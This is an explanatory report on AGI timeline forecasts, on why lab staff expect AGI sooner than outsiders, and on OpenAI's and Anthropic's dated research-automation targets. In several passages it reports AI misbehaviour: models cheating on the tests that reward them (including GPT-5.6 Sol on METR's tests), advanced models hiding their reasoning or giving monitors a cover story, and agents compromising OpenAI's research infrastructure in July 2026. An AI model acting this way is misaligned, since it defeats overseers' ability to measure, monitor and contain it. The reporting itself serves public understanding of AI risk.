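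*AI 2027* has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The team's adjusted range, based on the 65% figure, is mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

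Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, though the post's writer co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge. The post lists some exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both arrived in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had predicted them for 2024 and 2025. A wave of AI propaganda that he predicted largely failed to appear.

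### Outside forecasts that missed

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, but the best scored 33%. By May, AI had nearly reached the level on METR's software tasks that the panel had forecast for the end of 2026. In both cases the panel underestimated AI progress, as lab staff would have predicted.

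Epoch AI published the results of a larger test, a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most respondents were early in careers related to AI.

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
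| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's respondents were very accurate on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some had guessed that labs would hesitate to report strong hacking scores. Their worst forecast was for revenue, which grew almost fivefold. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that many assumed would have produced only $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but about 0.6% did.

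Metaculus is harder to score. Its users' median date for AGI moved from 2031 to 2032 between April 2023 and July 2026, even though AI beat one benchmark after another. The later date still implies that their yearly chance of AGI rose, from about 8% to about 11%, because at a constant yearly chance the median would have stayed eight years away and reached 2034.

Marcus, a sceptic, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of ten challenges he had set, and Taylor scores the prediction as correct. The challenges range from things ordinary people can do to work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at about zero.

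### Why AGI forecasts mostly can't be scored

Predictions about AGI are harder to check than benchmark forecasts because AGI is a single event with no agreed definition. Musk says it has already been surpassed, Demis Hassabis says it hasn't arrived, and there is no agreed way to settle who is right. Benchmark forecasts predict a specific score on a specific test by a specific date, and each year brings dozens of results to compare them with.

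Even with a perfect definition of AGI, each year without it would be only weak evidence about whose forecast is better. If the yearly chance of AGI is 16% on Hassabis's forecast and 2% on the expert panel's, a year without AGI provides only about 0.2 bits of evidence in the panel's favor. That is roughly a fifth of the evidence Redwood claimed from Amodei's one remark about code.

Benchmark scores don't settle whose AGI timeline is right, because people can agree on the scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI in the early 2030s, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil doubts that high test scores bring AI close to doing whole jobs, so a year of rapid gains in scores could leave both of them equally pleased with their record. Revenue bears more directly on their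 dispute, since customers pay for work done, and its growth surprised even people who expected AGI soon.

Whether the labs or their critics have the better record depends on which predictions are counted. Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect the most from AI, so a collection of expired predictions will be full of overestimates. Lab staff who expected less made few dated predictions that can be checked. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because everyone answered the same questions, and respondents with shorter and longer timelines were about equally accurate. But 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so the comparison included almost no one with Erdil's view.

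## Why people inside the labs expect AGI sooner than most outsiders

In Epoch AI's survey, people with short timelines predicted a year of AI progress about as well as people with longer ones, so better forecasting probably doesn't explain why lab staff expect AGI sooner. Staff may have seen models that outsiders haven't. The labs may attract people who already expected AGI soon, and staff may profit from the belief or pick it up from colleagues. They may also generalize to all work from software, where AI has advanced unusually fast. These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions.

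### Earlier information

Lab staff use their best models before customers do, and some models never reach customers at all. In August 2026 Anthropic described one that it called "Model 2" and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. They saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less sure of its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains. By October it had trained two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

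Staff can also use these models on a larger scale. Parekh compares an Anthropic research run that produced 31 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 36 hours with the roughly 3 million available in that time on a $200-a-month plan. At list prices, the larger run would cost only about $1,250, which many universities could pay, but they can't buy access to the unreleased model.

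If early access explains short timelines, outsiders who get the same access should move towards the insiders' view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is close to a test of this. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

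The team had thought a marked speed-up unlikely because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on ever more computing power, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times, above the 1.7 Anthropic had published, because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

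Learning that progress has sped up can bring a forecast forward by many years. Suppose an outsider in late 2026 expects AGI in 2050, after 24 more years at the old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays doubled, the forecast becomes 2038. At three times the old pace it becomes 2034, still about four years after the date by which Demis Hassabis gives AGI a 50% chance. Further acceleration would close that gap. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the work.

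Whether the acceleration continues depends on its cause. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both could be partly right, because labs spend money on experiments and staff as well as training. If AI is the main cause, each model can speed up work on the next, but progress driven by spending will slow when budgets stop growing.

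Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. An outsider who still expects AGI later after reading the public version may be reasoning well from weaker evidence.

Insiders also see evidence that could mislead them. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. An employee who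 feels 12 times as productive while the company improves its models only twice as fast could easily expect AGI too soon.

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. Its more than two dozen sources described a debate over whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The worries included models learning to cheat on the tests that reward them during training, and the most advanced models hiding their reasoning or giving their monitors a cover story. These fears could lead people to expect AGI sooner, because they come with reports of rapid gains in mathematics and AI research. But a model can be hard to control while still far worse than people at most jobs, and the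 sources may not be typical of staff.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* also cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who says that attitudes among people he knows at the labs began to shift in June because of what they saw in internal tests. The information explanation predicts this kind of shift after new results, though Curran is relying on his own acquaintances.

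Early access to models can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders eventually see most of what insiders saw. In spring 2026, when the public could use far better models than any lab had in 2023, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Hassabis had said in 2023 that AGI might be less than a decade away. The institute's strict definition of AGI explains some of this gap, but seeing models a few months earlier explains little of it.

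Inside information alone also doesn't easily explain how some insiders respond to missed dates. A forecaster who relied only on such information would take a failed prediction as a sign that it was misleading, but Elon Musk moved his date for AGI back by about a year each year and remained just as confident. Shane Legg settled on 2028 before DeepMind existed, so he can't have got the date from its internal results.

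### Selection

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to apply to a company that is trying to build it. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers have short timelines and that they are five times as likely as others to join a lab. They would then make up 36% of new staff. If they were also twice as likely to stay, they would make up 53% of those who remained, even if nobody changed their mind.

If this explanation is right, staff should already have short timelines when they join. Legg did, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. By that December his median was 2027, though the change could reflect ChatGPT's public release in November as well as anything he saw at work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent AI safety researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit MIRI, with their decision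 to enter the field. He wrote about recursive self-improvement, so his readers had met the idea of an intelligence explosion before they had a job that could reward them for believing in it.

OpenAI's early staff vote, in which half the lab bet on AGI by about 2035, is better evidence because it covers a company rather than a few well-known people. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had published at AI conferences put the even-odds date at 2061. The definitions and years differ, but OpenAI's employees appear to have expected AGI decades sooner than their profession did even before ChatGPT, when they had much less unreleased technology to learn from.

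The effect of departures on a lab's average timeline is harder to predict. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the danger was close, so his departure slightly lengthened the average timeline of the remaining staff. Yann LeCun's departure from Meta shortened the average there. A lab could measure these effects by asking everyone who receives a job offer, including those who decline, when they expect AGI, and asking them again a year later.

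A large selection effect would make agreement about AGI among a thousand lab employees much weaker evidence than the same agreement among a thousand researchers picked at random. It wouldn't show that the employees are wrong, since some may have joined early because they already understood how well larger models would work.

### Commercial interest

Forecasting an early date for AGI can help a lab raise money and recruit, and it makes employees' shares look more valuable. If these incentives were the main reason insiders expect AGI sooner, their public forecasts would be earlier than their private ones, and people with no financial stake would give later dates.

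Coxon described the opposite in the resignation post that Axios quoted. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and express fear in private. He had no Anthropic shares to protect, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), because he left after four months and shares take six to vest, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His account is one person's report of private conversations about danger, not about when AGI will arrive. But a company that invented the danger to impress investors would have little reason to tone it down in public.

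Anthropic also seems to have been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its work. In its published risk report in August, it put the gain at less than a factor of two. In an unpublished version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

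Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold, so it had a reason to report a figure below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Commercial interest can therefore lead a lab to understate its progress as well as exaggerate it.

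Not all investors welcome alarming forecasts either. Some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to curb his talk of doom, while another thought his warnings credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and they first fell below their listing price in early trading on the day Axios published its article about unreleased models, though one day's trading doesn't show what caused the fall. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to assure Wall Street that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. Predicting AGI soon helps them persuade Wall Street but makes it harder to reassure governments.

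The timelines of METR's staff are the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because METR has no model to sell. More than half of the METR employees in Nikola Jurkovic's informal poll had a median date for AGI before the end of 2030. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, donations pay for METR's work and it accepts no compensation, though the labs give it access to models and tokens to run them. Its staff need good relations with the labs, and their work seems more urgent if AGI is near, but these interests are less direct than owning shares.

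Ege Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, even though investors' enthusiasm about AGI would benefit his company, Mechanize.

None of this rules out motivated belief. An engineer with valuable shares may sincerely expect AGI soon because they have looked harder for flaws in arguments that it is distant than in arguments that it is near.

### Conformity

No engineer can personally study chip production, training data, robotics and the economics of automation, so most people take much of their timeline from others. If ten colleagues say 2029 and nine of them got it from the tenth, a new employee may mistake one forecast for ten independent ones. This can happen even when everyone is rational and willing to disagree.

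David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, studies AI safety and what rationality requires of people with limited time and information. Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* covers his scepticism about the singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. He has argued in print that good ideas become harder to find, so smarter systems need not produce faster progress. Someone whose friends all expect an intelligence explosion may hear this objection only in a form that is easy to dismiss. Thorstad has his own aim, which is to get people to spend more time and money on problems affecting the world today.

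METR's team had taken a similar argument seriously before it saw Anthropic's data, so at least one group close to the labs knew of the objection. Its members still disagreed about the size of the speed-up after months of studying the same evidence, which suggests they were not under strong pressure to conform.

If people take their timelines from those around them, their predicted dates should cluster by social circle even when everyone has the same evidence. The forum writer aog calls such circles "scenes" and gives the people around Epoch AI as an example, listing long timelines among their shared ideas. Epoch's researchers know the benchmark results and computing trends as well as anyone outside a lab, so lack of information can't explain their later dates. aog also points out that most people within a scene disagree on many important questions, and a group can share an argument because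 the argument is good.

Academics may conform too. The AI researcher David Krueger, quoted in Transformer, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on the existential risks of AI as "very fringe". If PhD students keep quiet about recursive self-improvement for fear of ridicule, their universities will look more sceptical than they are. The gap between labs and universities could therefore come from pressure to conform in both places.

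The short timelines in METR's poll of its staff count against marketing as the explanation, but either conformity or selection would also produce them. METR's staff work in Berkeley, a centre of AI safety research, and they chose to measure how close AI is to dangerous capabilities.

### Extrapolating from software

Lab staff spend their days on coding and AI research, which AI has changed sooner than most other work. They may expect other jobs to follow at a similar pace. Both sides of the argument cite METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

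| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the newer trend at one doubling about every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI would complete year-long software projects half the time by about mid-2028, and if each takes seven months, by spring 2030. Either date implies a short timeline for someone who thinks such a system would soon automate AI research.

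Measurements of how long a task AI models can complete have become much less reliable as the models improve. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating, and METR trusted neither number. The estimates also depend heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

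Some forecasters have used other benchmarks to fill the gap. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* inferred a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview at 50% success. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated around 40 hours at 50% and about six hours at 80%. METR's later result at 80% was about four hours, according to Naam.

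Sceptics accept that the curve rises quickly but doubt that it describes real work. Lee points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often have to figure out what needs doing and rely on others to finish it. Naam compares the curve with data from inside the labs, where AI completes tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He attributes part of the difference to METR timing generally skilled programmers, since an expert in the relevant field might finish up to ten times faster.

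A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real tasks lengthened as fast as benchmark tasks, doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the figure down. If the slower growth lasts, the extrapolation fails even for AI research, where insiders should have the best evidence.

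METR has its own evidence that research is harder to automate than coding. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete in public. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. Newer models may do better, but even the best of the six were cheaper than people only for small improvements.

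The idea that working with software shortens people's timelines has mixed support. If it were enough on its own, computer scientists should expect faster progress than economists do, but the two groups' forecasts differed little in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The questions compared were not about AGI dates, however. Past predictions support the explanation better. Sam Altman's 2025 forecast that agents would join the workforce came closest to being right in programming, and evidence from other kinds of work was thin. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that longer autonomous runs won't by themselves persuade companies to hand work over. Hospital managers and lawyers know the obstacles in their own workplaces, and lab staff have no early access to that knowledge.

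## Dated targets for automated research and how labs plan by them

Labs that plan around a date usually choose one for a capability narrower than AGI, especially AI that can do AI research. A lab can test that capability every day on its own staff's work and benefits immediately from any improvement. OpenAI has gone furthest, setting public targets for September 2026, which it says it met, and March 2028.

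Managers may set a target date that differs from their forecast. If they aim for March 2028, they may privately expect to get there a year early or two years late, and they may have picked the date to make people hurry.

### Why labs moved away from dating AGI

A deadline for AGI is useful only if people can tell whether they have met it, and there is no agreed definition of AGI. This mattered in OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models, which put a great deal of money at stake. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. That test measures commercial success, which may not match a system's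 capability.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract on 28 October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The new terms therefore relied much more on calendar years, but OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

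On the same day, Altman and Pachocki announced the targets for automated research in a livestream. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes them as OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research, released as part of a broad reorganisation. It also reports that the company had stopped describing AGI as an all-knowing intelligence and now talked about tools, including a "personal AGI" to help people at work and at home. A tool that improves with every release has no obvious arrival date. Less than a year later, the software developer Simon Willison wrote of recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, "I think it's their new AGI".

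An automated researcher also matters more to a lab than most other things AI might do, since it could speed up everything else. The Information called it the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI and gave it as one reason OpenAI had concentrated on coding. A model that writes code well can run experiments, which take up much of researchers' time.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

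Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He warned, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He gave no probability, so meeting the first date can't show whether OpenAI forecasts well.

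Pachocki described the researcher as a system that would form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with limited supervision, and said it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". He required less of the intern, but still wanted it to handle whole packages of work from start to finish and reliably propose the next experiment.

The plan needed hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $47 billion per gigawatt. Altman wanted to eventually add a gigawatt every week at about $20 billion each, or just over $1 trillion a year.

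Pachocki's technical bet was on in-context compute, OpenAI's term for letting a model reason for longer on a problem. By March 2026, the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The goal brought together work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

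### The September 2026 claim

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had met the intern target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This is an easier standard than the one Pachocki described a year earlier. It doesn't require the system to propose experiments, and OpenAI acknowledges that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write. In March the goal was an "autonomous" intern, but by September the intern worked "under human direction". The earlier descriptions come from journalists' summaries, so OpenAI may not have changed its internal standard. Human interns also work on well-defined tasks under somebody's direction. But OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and ran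 the test, without publishing a detailed test in advance.

Its best-known figure is that the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 is about 25 hours, roughly what one agent could log by running day and night. An hour spent watching a training run counts the same as an hour spent designing a new training method. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, because an agent can write in minutes what takes a person an afternoon.

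OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and that the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about the salary of a junior engineer. The figures use the prices an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. They also measure how much AI people use, so an agent that wastes half its effort looks twice as valuable as one that does the same work without waste. OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

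Success rates are more relevant to the claim. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. In the most recent six months, though, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition mentions tasks of a few days, which are several times longer.

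Some of the plainer evidence is more convincing. At OpenAI, fewer researchers came to the office hours that teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power.

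### What the November update added

OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November. The table compares the two reports, using figures from OpenAI and from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per workday of human labour | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |
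| Median daily use at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use by the top tenth | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

The agent-workday figures use different units. Someone who works five days a week and runs agents all seven would use about eight agent-workdays per workday in October. If OpenAI otherwise counted the same way, agent time grew about 2.6 times in two months, more than it appears from the table.

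In the November edition of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An intern who finished about a third of day-long assignments without help would be useful but would still need regular supervision. The rates depend on which tasks people choose to hand over.

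Success rates vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but in 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for serving models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

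These success rates allow a rough check on the 2028 date. If an agent's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, the two March rates imply 50% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, and the October rates imply 50% success at about two and a quarter hours. That length therefore doubled roughly every five months. An automated researcher would have to handle whole projects, which might take a person 1,000 hours, or half a working year. At the same pace, agents would reach that length in about mid-2030. Reaching it by March 2028 would require a doubling every two months. Each curve is based on only two success rates, and OpenAI's goal allows for human supervision. Still, the trend in its own figures is too slow for the target unless progress speeds up or the automated researcher needs a lot of help.

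OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If 60% of a team with these agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. It is probably also more believable, because OpenAI's question made people weigh the agents against other resources, if only hypothetically.

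People still supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

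OpenAI most needs to know whether its models are improving faster. On its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, progress since August 2025 had run at 16.4 points a year, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. But agent time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. Most of the period measured came before agents ran for so long, so a larger effect on progress may not have shown up yet.

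### The superalignment deadline

OpenAI had set a dated research goal before, in July 2023, when it gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means making it do what people intend. It promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it do much of the work.

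OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised 20%.

The promise was weaker than it sounded because OpenAI fixed the amount in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also spread the amount over four years without saying how much the team would get each year, so the deadline put no pressure on anybody, and the company could delay handing over the chips for years without visibly breaking its word. The deadline, July 2027, has not passed yet, but the team no longer exists under that name.

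By contrast, the automated researcher could help every research team. OpenAI now presents it as a safety tool too, because a system that can do AI research could also study alignment.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In a March 2025 submission to the US government on AI policy, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the date to argue for government testing of models, tighter controls on chip exports and 50 more gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027. The early date made these requests sound urgent, but it was not tied to a product or research milestone. The Indian Express reported that when METR finished its review of Anthropic at the end of October 2026, people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

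Anthropic publishes a measurement of its own progress in automating research, without a target. Its R&D Automation Index uses ratings by Anthropic's own models to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic released the figure with other measures of the pace of AI development.

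The index's two published points are not enough to predict a date. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would be just over half in February 2027, but if it followed the S-shaped curve that many new technologies follow, it would be above 90% by then. Both projections fit the published points and assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

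METR warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like a surge. Even so, METR's outside review of internal data is a stronger check than OpenAI's grading of its own target, though OpenAI has published more for outsiders to examine.

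Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dates for safety work. Its goals include stronger information security and automated attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic presents them as public goals it will grade itself on, not as binding commitments. A schedule like this would have made it easier to hold OpenAI to its superalignment promise.

Google DeepMind uses its date as a planning assumption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers wrote that they were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks would exist by 2030. Because it might come sooner, they wanted safety methods that the company could apply at short notice, and they concentrated on methods that fit current ways of training models. Like Meta's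 spending on data centres, this plan makes sense even if such AI has only a modest chance of arriving that early. The plan gives less attention to research that would take ten years to produce results.

### What a date changes inside a company

OpenAI's 2028 target affected what its people worked on. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, as the company hired people and existing researchers moved over. Growth picked up after the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the incident probably sped up this shift more than the target did.

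If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, it will also need to be able to supervise that system by then. In September the company wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it couldn't assume safety work would keep pace.

Investors and customers heard the dates too. OpenAI announced them alongside the $1.4 trillion plan and a new corporate structure, and a company that needs that much money benefits from saying what the money will buy. In *The work now within reach*, an essay for businesses, OpenAI reused the 3.1 agent-workdays figure to show that agents make more work worth doing. Researchers see the figure as a measure of their workflow, but a potential customer could easily take it as evidence that agents triple a company's output.

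A target can also draw attention away from what it doesn't cover. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automated the work. A team watching for an automated researcher in 2028 could likewise fail to notice if people with good AI assistants doubled the pace of progress in 2027. OpenAI now reports indicators of acceleration as well as milestones, which makes this oversight less likely.

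If labs measure progress by the share of research handed to agents, a target tied to coding may also lead managers to favour projects that are easy to delegate over better ones that aren't. In the November figures, agents were much better at watching experiments than at building the environments in which models train.

### How the 2026 pauses tested the targets

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing power still going to experiments on Astra-class models was used to test the new safeguards.

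On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell another 59%, but the amount given to other models rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may move chips to other research without slowing AI overall.

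A month later, OpenAI still said it had met its intern target on time. The pause could hardly have prevented this, because the claim was based on how researchers used agents that were already running, and the restrictions applied mostly to training new ones. A similar pause is more likely to delay the March 2028 target, since OpenAI will probably need several more generations of models to meet it.

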